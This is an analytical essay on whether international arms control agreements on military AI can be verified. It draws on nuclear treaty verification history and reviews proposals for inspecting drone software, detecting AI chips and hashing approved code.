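# Arguments before 2023 that AI arms control could not be verified

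## What does it take to verify an arms control agreement?

In an arms control agreement, states promise to limit how they make, hold or use a weapon. States have made such agreements about chemical weapons, long-range missiles and nuclear tests, and over the past decade or so campaigners and researchers have proposed similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI). Before 2023, many writers on arms control held that nobody could check whether states were keeping to an agreement on AI. They pointed out that AI is software, which copies easily and leaves no trace comparable to the radioactive material in a bomb, and that armies and ordinary businesses use much the same programs. Other researchers have since proposed checking limits on AI development through the specialised chips it needs. Whether those proposals answer the older doubts depends a good deal on what counts as checking, and most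 experience of checking arms control agreements comes from nuclear weapons.

Such checking is usually called verification. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a United Nations definition of it as the "collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. Computer scientists also use the word for analysing whether a program behaves as it should, but Mittelsteadt sets that sense aside.

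The definition leaves open how good the information has to be. Ambassador Paul Nitze gave a well-known answer in 1988, when the US Senate was considering the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side its benefit. Ola Dahlman, who chaired the scientific expert group for the nuclear test ban talks, recounts Nitze's answer in *Arms control verification* (2010), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

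This standard allows violations too small to affect anyone's security to go unnoticed, and Dahlman thinks few verification systems, if any, can catch minor ones. It does rule out breakout, in which a state moves quickly from compliance to a violation that matters before anyone can respond. Monitoring can also be useful when it doesn't reliably catch cheating. General John Shalikashvili, who reviewed the test ban treaty for the US president, argued that it deters potential violators as long as they cannot be sure of escaping detection. Mittelsteadt applies the same reasoning to AI, assuming that a state with enough will and money could fool inspectors but concluding that this makes verification imperfect, not pointless.

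Somebody has to decide what "militarily significant" means, and Dahlman notes that governments have disagreed about whether the same verification system was adequate. So a claim that a treaty "cannot be verified" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies how large a violation they have in mind and how much warning the other side would need.

### Counting missiles

The first Soviet-American missile agreements relied on what each side could observe from outside. In the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, both countries promised not to start building new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. They checked each other's compliance by "national technical means", which are satellites, radar and other intelligence tools that a state operates itself. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections because it feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI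 Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

Satellites were enough partly because the treaties limited the missiles, submarines and bombers that could deliver a surprise attack, which was what negotiators worried about most. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the treaties covered warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. A missile silo or a submarine has a plain signature, meaning a physical trace such as size, heat or radiation that an outsider can detect, while a warhead in a storeroom is much harder to see.

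The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, abolished a whole class of weapon, ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and put foreign inspectors on the ground. The later START I (1991) and New START (2010) treaties, which limited long-range weapons, followed broadly the same procedure. Each side listed how many weapons of each type it had at each base, and kept the list up to date. The other side's inspectors then chose a listed base, arrived at short notice and compared what they found with the list. They mostly used simple methods, counting items and measuring their length. New START was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

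Declarations are useful even though a state can lie in them, because a detailed lie is easier to expose. Baker observes that if Russia reported only a national total of missiles, the United States would need to know about many Russian bases to prove the total false, whereas a single visit can disprove a base-by-base list. The two sides monitored three missile assembly plants more closely. Thirty foreign monitors lived beside each plant, watched its perimeter and checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it cost a lot and added little.

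Inspectors visited only declared sites, so finding secret ones was left to satellites and spies. Baker finds one allegation of serious secret cheating across the three treaties with extensive inspections. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively counts this as a success for American monitoring, though the treaty still collapsed in 2019. Neither side is widely thought to have tried the worst violation available, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows for certain that the system would have caught it.

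Inspections also last only as long as the inspected state allows them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Russia stopped carrying out New START's verification provisions and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the US or Russian nuclear arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

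### Accounting for fissile material

Verification has to be more sensitive when a state has promised to own no nuclear weapons, because even a single bomb is then a significant violation. A few extra missiles make little difference between two states that own thousands of warheads. Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through a system it calls safeguards.

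The agency mainly tracks fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Obtaining this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Early skeptics of AI treaties objected that AI had no equivalent. Nuclear technology is still dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can be rearranged to enrich it for a weapon, so inspectors cannot treat their presence alone as proof of a weapons program.

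Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work much like auditors. A state declares its nuclear facilities and the material in each, and the operators keep accounts of that material. Inspectors visit to count and weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to laboratories. They put seals on stored material that show whether anyone has opened it, and install cameras to record between visits. Because they cannot measure everything closely, they check many containers quickly and roughly, which would reveal a large theft from a few of them, and measure a random sample precisely, which would reveal small thefts from many. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

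The IAEA uses "significant quantities" to define how much missing material matters. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can no longer be ruled out. The agency's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of that isotope. Both figures allow for losses in processing.

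The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to make weapon components, assuming it already has the necessary plants and has prepared the other parts of the bomb. The work would take seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Such estimates help the agency decide how often to inspect. For highly enriched uranium, its goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran. This expresses Nitze's standard in kilograms and days, but because a month is longer than seven to ten days, a state that had everything else ready could in principle finish the metal parts before the agency detected the loss.

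The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that they are not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the agency's figure. Adopting the lower number would mean inspecting about twice as often, which the agency would struggle to pay for. Budgets and politics thus influenced the threshold even in the field that AI writers treat as the model.

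The system has a very good record at declared facilities. Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. The failures happened outside declared facilities. Thorne (1992), who served on the agency's team in Iraq, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre, where the declared facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site. After the war, the first team to visit another site, Tarmiya, noticed an electricity supply far too large for the transformer factory that Iraq had declared. Acting on intelligence tips, a second team chased and photographed a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq then admitted to a secret enrichment programme and to nearly 400 tonnes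 of unreported natural uranium.

Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities that the early safeguards missed. The system's designers had concentrated on checking that declarations were correct. It is much harder to check that they are complete, because inspectors must show that nothing relevant exists anywhere else in the country. The negotiators had apparently assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report hidden plants, and that states would never accept inspectors with wide powers to roam.

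They changed their minds about the second point because of Iraq. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states that sign up to report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places beyond their declared facilities. A typical investigation might start with a tip from an intelligence agency, after which inspectors go to the building and wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up stray particles of uranium. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while under such a protocol, but calls the protocols nearly untested in this respect. The protocols also cannot force a state to let inspectors in. In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025, and out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had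 declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A refusal is still informative, and the agency can report a state merely for making verification impossible.

### How an AI model is made and run

To apply this to AI, one needs to know what there is to inspect. A modern AI model is essentially a very long calculation with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. At the start, the weights are more or less random and the model is useless. Its developers collect data, such as text, photographs or radar recordings, and choose an algorithm, the procedure a computer will use to adjust the weights. The computer feeds the model a piece of data, compares the model's output with the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats these steps with many more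 pieces of data. This process is called a training run.

Training one of the largest AI models keeps thousands of AI chips busy for weeks or months. These chips are processors specialised for AI calculations, and they usually sit together in a data centre. The computing power they supply is called compute, and people measure the size of a training run by counting its operations, or single arithmetic steps. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Half as many chips would need 200 days. Better algorithms can reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, an improvement known as algorithmic efficiency.

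Training produces a file containing the finished weights, which hold the model's abilities. Running the model is called inference. The computer loads the weights, takes in a question or a camera image, and calculates an answer. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but serving millions of users can also require many chips. Training and inference can happen in different places. A company might use a large data centre to train a model that recognises vehicles, then copy the weights to a small computer aboard a drone, which runs the model in flight.

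### Rules on use and rules on development

An agreement could apply at either end of this process. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, observe that older treaties also applied at different stages of a weapon's life. Some denied states the underlying technology, while others only restricted how armies could use it in war.

A use rule governs what a military AI system may do or control. Mittelsteadt's main example is a requirement that a human stay involved in every decision to use force. To check compliance, an inspector would have to establish what the software in a particular drone can command, and whether anything other than a person can give the order to fire.

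A development rule governs how AI systems are made. Baker imagines a few leading countries agreeing that any training run above a certain amount of compute needs advance approval from an independent safety auditor. An inspector would then have to find out whether anyone had carried out such a run without approval, but would not necessarily need to know what the resulting model was for. Some proposals fall between development rules and use rules. In another of Baker's examples, large models for autonomous weapons would have to be trained in particular ways to make them less likely to misbehave. Most people who doubted verification before 2023 were thinking about use rules, while most later proposals concern development.

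## Who doubted that AI could be verified, and how firmly?

Most of the main policy writing on AI arms control between 2018 and 2022 stopped short of saying that verification could never work. The firmest official judgment came from a US government commission, which held in 2021 that nobody could yet verify such agreements and asked for research to change that. Other authors thought verification would be hard, or thought the usual methods would fail and looked for new ones. A few well-known writers on military AI did not address the question. These differences matter because new technology can overturn a claim about what inspectors can do today much more easily than a claim that AI is uncheckable by its nature.

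### The earlier argument over cyber weapons

The problem first arose with cyber weapons because, like AI, they consist of software. In 2018 Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan asked why states had no cyber arms control agreements. Nelson (2019), in *Innovation Acceleration, Digitization, and the Arms Control Imperative*, extended the worry to military technology in general. She argued that older weapons were becoming digital and that many newer ones were digital from the start, which helped them spread. Arms control regimes depend on lists of controlled items, and governments were updating those lists more slowly than engineers were developing technology that belonged on them.

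Nelson was very pessimistic and called the coming problem "far from manageable". But she was writing mainly about how to stop technology from spreading, which requires knowing what leaves a country. Checking whether a state has kept a promise requires knowing what it has done with the things it already has. Digital files make both tasks harder, so her argument partly applies to verification. It doesn't show that compliance can't be checked, and Nelson wanted governments to preserve and broaden the existing regimes.

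There is also some doubt about how much the cyber precedent proves. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the struggle to agree on norms for cyberspace to disputes over basic definitions, some states' wish to avoid limits, and the lack of a clearly shared interest among the United States, China and Russia in how states should behave there. Better inspection would not have fixed these problems, so the lack of cyber agreements is at best weak evidence that limits on software cannot be verified.

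### Judgments on military AI, 2018 to 2021

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite Horowitz's 2018 article on AI and military power, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, when they compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Skeptics of AI arms control often start from this comparison. It supports the view that AI will be widely available and that a total ban is unrealistic. It does not by itself show that no limit could be verified, since states agreed on rules for submarines and aircraft without controlling engines.

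Maas (2019) was fairly hopeful about arms control in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* He drew on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that established norms can slow or even reverse the spread of a weapon, and that organised networks of experts can get arms control started. But he also expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", which complex systems produce even when everyone is careful, and concluded that promises of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate. This doubt is about safety rather than verification, since a state could keep a human in charge of every strike, convince inspectors of it, and still have an accident.

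Lueck (2019) made the most systematic case for doubt in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, a report for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt about AI that learns from data and controls weapons. He went through the properties of a weapon that arms control normally relies on and argued that it cannot rely on any of them for such AI.

Lueck first considered a weapon's outward appearance. Treaties often limit the vehicle that carries a weapon, as the missile treaties did. But "middleware", software that lets a program work with different hardware, might allow the same AI to steer a drone, an underwater vehicle or a rocket. If states limited one kind of vehicle, Lueck expected the AI to be used in another.

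Some agreements limit what a weapon can do, as the nuclear test ban does with explosions. Lueck argued that a state could use software updates to add functions to an AI weapon after an inspection, or to remove them for the duration of one. Lueck's example of a software update was the F-22 fighter, which the US Air Force had updated so that it could fire newer weapons and identify targets better.

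Other treaties depend on how a weapon works. Landmines and cluster munitions, for example, are banned because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Lueck saw two obstacles to finding out how an AI system works. Programmers normally convert a program into machine code before installing it, and the original is hard to recover. Even when the original is available, a learned model may have millions of parameters, and its own developers may be unable to explain its decisions.

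Lueck concluded that these traditional approaches were exhausted, but he thought states might still achieve arms control by monitoring AI during development or after deployment. One option during development was a register of military research. He cautioned that the register would require great openness, which rivals could exploit to copy the work, and that the overlap with civilian research would make intentions hard to judge.

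For deployed weapons he turned to a recorder that Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann had proposed in 2013. The weapon would store the data leading up to each attack, and the state that owned it would keep the record. A separate "glass box" would hold a time stamp and a hash, a short code computed from the record. Changing even one bit of the record would change the hash, so the state could not edit it later without being detected. If others suspected an illegal attack, the state would have to hand the record to an international authority. The method is clever but narrow. It can help establish what happened in a suspicious attack by a weapon that carries the recorder, but a rival cannot use it to learn in advance what the rest of the arsenal can do.

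Lueck therefore thinks that existing methods cannot verify limits on AI weapons, but that new ones might. His first argument is more open to challenge than the other two. If the worry is swarms of small armed drones, states could ban all small armed drones whatever software they carry, an option Scharre and Lamberth later raised. States could still move the software elsewhere, but that wouldn't matter as long as the drones were the dangerous part.

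Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report is an imperfect fit for this debate because they explicitly left arms control outside its scope, though they called it worth exploring. They came closest to discussing verification when they noted that moving military capabilities into software could make it harder for governments to judge each other's strength. They added that the opposite could happen if AI improved intelligence analysis enough to expose more of what militaries have.

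Horowitz and Scharre concentrated instead on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and shared rules of behaviour, which states adopt to avoid a war that neither side wants. These measures usually need less checking than a treaty because a state gives up less by joining, but Horowitz and Scharre saw that this advantage shrinks as the commitments grow. A country that cut its own military AI because it trusted others to follow a code of conduct would be vulnerable if they cheated. Horowitz and Scharre thought this a particular problem for democracies, which are often more likely to comply with what they sign, and suggested it might push states towards a less formal code.

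In a study for Georgetown in February 2021, Mittelsteadt set out the pessimistic view in order to answer it. The best-known statement of that view appeared soon afterwards in the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and national security. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners called arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems "currently technically unverifiable".

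The word "currently" leaves room for change, and the commissioners wanted the Departments of Defense and Energy to lead in developing verification technology. This technology would assure other countries that a weapon was working as intended without revealing sensitive details of its operation. The commissioners expected effective verification to be necessary for any future legally binding limits. Their claim was about weapon systems and did not address whether anyone could check a limit on large training runs.

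The Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, only partly because of concerns about verification. It believed that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war under human authority, and that American procedures could ensure this. It found little evidence that US competitors had equally rigorous procedures. Someone who held these views might oppose a ban even if compliance could be verified perfectly.

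The commissioners also wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same, although they thought nobody could check such a promise. They argued that it could still be stabilising, because a country confident that its rivals are not automating their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own.

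The commissioners described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but this seems to be the wrong name. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise that can't be checked is worth very little. Their argument requires what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep humans in charge as long as it expects the other to do so. A promise can help there, since neither side gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. In a footnote, the commissioners acknowledged that leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order might automate regardless.

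Governments later made promises of this kind. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons, though his examples do not include Russia. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such decisions.

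### Verification as one condition among several

In 2022 Thomas Reinhold, a German researcher on arms control and software, wrote that arguments that AI could not be verified "dominate the current discourse". He disputed them and pointed to quantities connected with AI that inspectors could measure.

That October Scharre and Lamberth published the most developed assessment of the period. They surveyed attempts at arms control from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions, and asked why some worked and others failed. They attributed the difference to desirability and feasibility, and expected arms control to have its best chance when both are high.

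The desirability of arms control depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. A weapon can seem horrible because of the injuries it causes, the harm it does to civilians, or the instability it brings. Scharre and Lamberth considered military value the most important factor. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, but they are so valuable to their owners that disarmament has failed. Gas is useful too, if only because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, but for most states that benefit does not outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

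Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it, whether they can verify each other's compliance, and how many states must take part. A rule such as "no gas" is easy to understand. Rules that permitted submarines and bombers but restricted their targets broke down in wartime. The Cold War missile treaties had complicated rules and still worked for a time, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute partly to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime.

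Verification matters in this scheme because states usually hold back out of fear that others will respond in kind, which works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of Hitler, who refrained from bombing British cities early in the Second World War because he feared retaliation. After German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated.

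States do not always need inspectors to check compliance. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas had no formal verification systems. The naval treaty may have lacked one because the parties assumed that they could see each other building battleships. On this account, states need only some means of seeing violations.

AI does badly on several of these conditions. Scharre and Lamberth compared a rule of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialisation", because AI has many uses and no agreed definition. Many countries would have to join an agreement. Violations would often be invisible, since a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one. Even an army hit by a drone may be unable to tell whether a person ordered the strike, whereas it would recognise a gas attack.

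Even so, Scharre and Lamberth judged the hurdles "not insurmountable in all instances" and looked for narrower rules that might be verifiable. They discussed inspections, limits on the physical features or visible behaviour of weapons, and restrictions on chips, all with reservations. They called inspections a weak solution as long as a state could change its software after the inspectors left. On chips, they wrote only that states could "conceivably" restrict large-scale compute if they could observe or track it.

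The framework also suggests that an agreement needs more verification when cheating is more tempting. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held without a formal verification system, but armies give up little by complying, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions may be similar, if most governments would rather make those decisions themselves. A ban on autonomous targeting would be a much harder case. Scharre and Lamberth note that militaries see AI as potentially "game-changing", and if a state expects a large advantage from cheating, its rivals have good reason to demand strong proof of compliance.

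I would not lean on the framework too heavily as a forecast.

Scharre and Lamberth built their framework from cases whose outcomes they already knew, and it is hard to judge a new weapon's "horribleness" in advance. They concede that such judgments are not always logical, and that it is not obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. States have also misjudged new weapons. Their early rules on gas covered only projectiles, so Germany could release gas from canisters. The framework is more useful for showing that weak verification is one of several obstacles, and that the others can make it more or less serious.

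### What the same authors said later

Scharre's emphasis had changed by May 2023, when he and Lamberth published a revised version of their argument, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Texas National Security Review*. Their general verdict hardly changed: AI arms control was "difficult but not impossible in all circumstances". They still thought inspections a weak option, for the same reason as before. But they had become much more confident about compute, writing that restricting access to it could be "particularly effective" for denying access to the most advanced AI.

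In the new version, Lamberth and Scharre emphasized two developments. The cost of training the largest models was concentrating the work in a few rich companies, and in October 2022 the US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made outside the United States. They also listed ways control through chips could fail, such as more efficient algorithms and leaked models.

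They had become more confident mostly about denying access to chips, though, which is not quite the same as verification. A country that controls the supply of chips can refuse to sell them without the buyer's agreement. Under a treaty that also limited the supplier, the other parties would need some way to check the supplier's own data centres. Export controls show that governments can control chips as a physical resource, which helps the case for verification but isn't enough to make it.

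In a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), Scharre compared advanced chips to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, as the key physical input that governments can control, and called the technology "in some ways immensely controllable". But he rejected the idea of taking AI away from militaries that might misuse it, saying it was too widely available, and said that a rule of "no AI or no autonomy" was probably impractical.

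These answers are consistent because they concern different systems. Scharre said controls on advanced chips would affect only the most computationally demanding AI applications and leave the other 99 per cent alone. The software aboard a small drone would presumably be in the 99 per cent. He also said he was now more concerned about the safety of the most capable AI systems than about autonomous weapons. So he became more optimistic about controlling frontier AI development but remained about as doubtful about broad bans on military AI.

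In 2026 Horowitz was still recommending confidence-building measures, as he had with Scharre in 2021. These included an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. He also pointed to a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed.

The older objection has defenders too. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, criticised the AI plans that the United States and China released in July 2025 for treating AI as a weapon that states could count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the industrial inputs to it. This is a good argument against trying to count "AI weapons", but a weaker one against limiting AI development, because chips are one of those inputs and can be counted.

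AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, argues that the difficulty is political. It says past treaties show that verification is possible but needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, and that such a time has passed. If so, better technical methods alone would not produce an agreement. But "trust" may be too strong a word. The United States and the Soviet Union reached several arms control agreements while they were openly hostile to each other, and they relied on their own satellites to verify the 1972 missile agreement.

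## Can inspectors check a capability that lies in software?

Suppose states agree that an armed drone may fly itself but that a person must order every shot. A drone that obeys this rule can look exactly like one that breaks it. If the owner lets inspectors examine the software, even an expert may not be able to tell what it will do. Even if the software complies, the owner can replace it the next day. Early skeptics made all of these points about rules on how weapons are used, and the replies answer some better than others.

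### Identical weapons and unreadable software

An observer may be able to see a self-navigating vehicle's cameras and other sensors but, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, not the algorithm that uses them. The sensors are weak evidence of self-navigation, since a remotely piloted drone needs cameras too.

Inspectors had to tell look-alike weapons apart long before AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. The two carried different warheads, so experts developed equipment that distinguished them by their neutron emissions. Identical appearance is thus a serious obstacle only if there is no hidden physical difference to measure. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, think AI has this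 problem. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check, but Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to detect that an AI system will do harm before it does any.

Inspectors could instead read the software. In a conventional program, an engineer with the original code can look for the instructions that release a weapon and see what triggers them. A learned model has no such instructions, only the millions of parameters that Lueck described. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to break such models down into parts that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods are not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

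Arms control has never required all experts to agree. But a government that accuses another of breaking a treaty needs evidence that third countries will believe, and a disputed interpretation of a neural network would be a poor basis for the accusation.

How much inspectors need to know about the software depends on what the treaty requires. If it required drones to distinguish buses from tanks reliably, inspectors would have to understand the model or test it very thoroughly. If it only required a person to order each shot, they could largely ignore how the model works and check whether it can fire the weapon without that order. Mittelsteadt's proposals depend on this distinction.

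### Why updates are the hardest problem

Better tools could in principle overcome both obstacles. Inspectors could open the drone, and interpretability research might one day let them read the model. But even a perfect inspection would only establish what the drone could do at the time. Scharre and Lamberth note that after the inspectors left, a state could quickly update the software on many weapons, far more easily than it could build extra missiles or enrichment plants.

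Inspectors might get much less warning of a software violation than they do under nuclear safeguards. A state that already had plutonium metal would still need a week or more to make weapon components, while a state that had already prepared a prohibited version of its drone software would need only the time it takes to install it. That might be less time than it takes to lodge a diplomatic protest, so verification would have little chance of meeting Nitze's standard.

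The argument assumes that the prohibited version is ready to use. An army that had never flown its drones in autonomous mode would risk relying on untested software, and field trials take time and may attract attention. But a state could do some of the testing in simulation or with undeclared drones. So the warning time is probably longer than the installation time, but still much shorter than for most physical weapons.

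A software update also cannot add missing hardware. If a drone has no electrical connection between its navigation computer and its weapon, new navigation software will not create one. The best replies to the update problem therefore make the prohibited capability depend on something a software change can't supply.

### Inspecting an armed drone

Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors open only the subsystems of a weapon that matter to the rule being checked. A drone, for example, consists of subsystems such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing, which often run their own programs under the direction of an operating system. Mittelsteadt attributes much of the pessimism about inspections to treating a weapon as a single block. If AI could be anywhere in a drone, an inspector would have to see all of its software, and no military is likely to allow that.

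His main example is a military drone that must not use force without a human decision. Before any inspection, the states agree on which parts to open. The subsystem that releases the weapon becomes a "verification zone", where inspectors may examine the hardware and code. The fuel management system becomes a "quarantine zone", which stays closed, because it has no bearing on the rule. The operating system is also quarantined, because its owner is likely to consider it too sensitive to show. Inspectors assume that anything in a quarantine zone may contain AI.

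The inspector then checks whether the weapon-release subsystem itself contains AI. If it doesn't, the inspector traces each of its inputs to its source to find out who or what can give it orders. If an input comes from a closed part of the drone, the inspector cannot certify the drone, because an AI could be sending orders through that input, but this does not show that the owner is cheating. If every input comes from an open subsystem without AI, and the orders lead back to a person, the drone passes.

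Few existing drones would be easy to inspect this way because their subsystems are highly interconnected, so Mittelsteadt suggests redesigning them. The simplest way to isolate the weapon is to leave out any physical connection between it and the closed parts. Where they need to communicate, a short program between them, called a "checkpoint", could accept certain messages from certain senders and block the rest. For example, it might let a navigation AI send the weapon target coordinates but not the command to fire. Inspectors could then concentrate on the checkpoint, which might be simple enough for them to understand fully.

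With this method, an inspector can establish that a drone's neural network has no connection to the trigger, even if nobody can interpret the network. The method also exposes less of the design than a full inspection, which matters to states worried about secrecy.

One gap, however, is the closed operating system. An operating system normally controls the memory and processor time of the programs that run on it, so one written to deceive inspectors could alter the checkpoint or forge a message from the pilot. A checkpoint that runs on the same computer as the secret software therefore gives inspectors rather weak assurance. It would be safer to give the weapon its own small processor, with nothing secret on it, and let inspectors examine everything that runs there.

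Inspecting the drone alone also wouldn't show whether a human gives the order to fire. The order usually arrives by radio, and a program at the control station could send it as easily as a person could. To trace it to a human, inspectors would have to treat the relevant part of the control station as a verification zone too. Even then, they would learn only that someone must press a button. The drone would pass inspection even if an AI picked the targets and the operator approved each one within a second, which may not be what the rule's drafters intended.

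Mittelsteadt acknowledges that checkpoints could slow a weapon down and that greater transparency could help hackers. He expects militaries to make the changes gradually as they develop new systems, and compares the effort to the destruction of American chemical weapons, which was still under way more than two decades after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The comparison shows that states sometimes accept slow and expensive obligations, but it is easier for a state to accept destroying a stockpile it no longer wants than redesigning weapons it wants to keep using.

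### Looking for AI chips

Mittelsteadt also proposes a method that doesn't require reading code. Inspectors could open a drone, or just its weapon-release subsystem, and look for AI chips. If the subsystem has none and is cut off from the rest of the drone, AI probably doesn't control weapon release. He considers this a crude test, best used to decide which systems to inspect more closely.

The test relies on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Mittelsteadt in 2021, that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). These are chips designed for one kind of task. Mittelsteadt concluded that inspectors could soon identify most machines with AI on board by their chips. He reasoned that AI programs perform huge numbers of similar multiplications, which specialised chips can carry out in parallel, with less precise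 numbers and faster access to memory. A large drone or a self-driving vehicle has to react immediately, so a military that had spent millions on one would presumably buy the best chip for the job.

The hardware of 2025 and 2026 supports Mittelsteadt's engineering argument better than his inspection method. Tesla's cars run their driving software on chips designed for that purpose, and Nvidia sells small AI computers called Jetson for robots and drones. But manufacturers also put AI circuits inside chips that do many other jobs. Apple has done this in its phones since 2017, and Qualcomm sells comparable chips for drones. Mittelsteadt explains subsystems using the example of an iPhone, where Siri uses AI and the flashlight app doesn't. An inspector who opened the phone would find both running on the same main chip.

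This makes the presence of an AI chip less informative. A drone may use one to steady its camera or avoid trees, which the rule in the example permits. The inspector still has to trace connections to find out whether the chip can send an order to the weapon.

The absence of an AI chip is not conclusive either. Even if McKinsey's figure was right, 30 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be other types, and Mittelsteadt acknowledges that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. He suggests that regulators may not need to worry about a system too slow to be a threat. That is more plausible for a large autonomous vehicle than for small armed drones, which can be dangerous in large numbers even if each is fairly simple. Looking for chips is still a reasonable check on a weapon-release subsystem that should contain almost no computing power, because any powerful processor there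 would need explaining.

None of this settles whether inspectors can detect large-scale AI development from the chips it uses. Such development requires thousands of chips in data centres, and looking for those is very different from looking for one chip in a drone.

### Detecting changes after the inspectors leave

Mittelsteadt agrees that an inspection provides certainty only for a very short time, so he proposes ways to detect later changes. In one, the inspector computes a hash of the approved code, as in the recorder that Lueck favoured, and keeps it as a fingerprint. To illustrate, Mittelsteadt put the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through a common hash function and got a string of 64 characters, from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the text. An inspector who returns a year later can hash the drone's code again and compare the results without having kept a copy.

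A device on the drone could also compute the fingerprint from time to time and broadcast it, so that inspectors wouldn't have to return. Mittelsteadt calls such a device theoretical.

The main weakness of hashing he discusses is the chance that someone breaks the hash function, which he considers immensely improbable. A cheat could more easily have the drone store a copy of the approved code for the device to hash while running a different program. To prevent this, inspectors would need trusted hardware that can detect which program is actually running and that the drone's owner can't tamper with.

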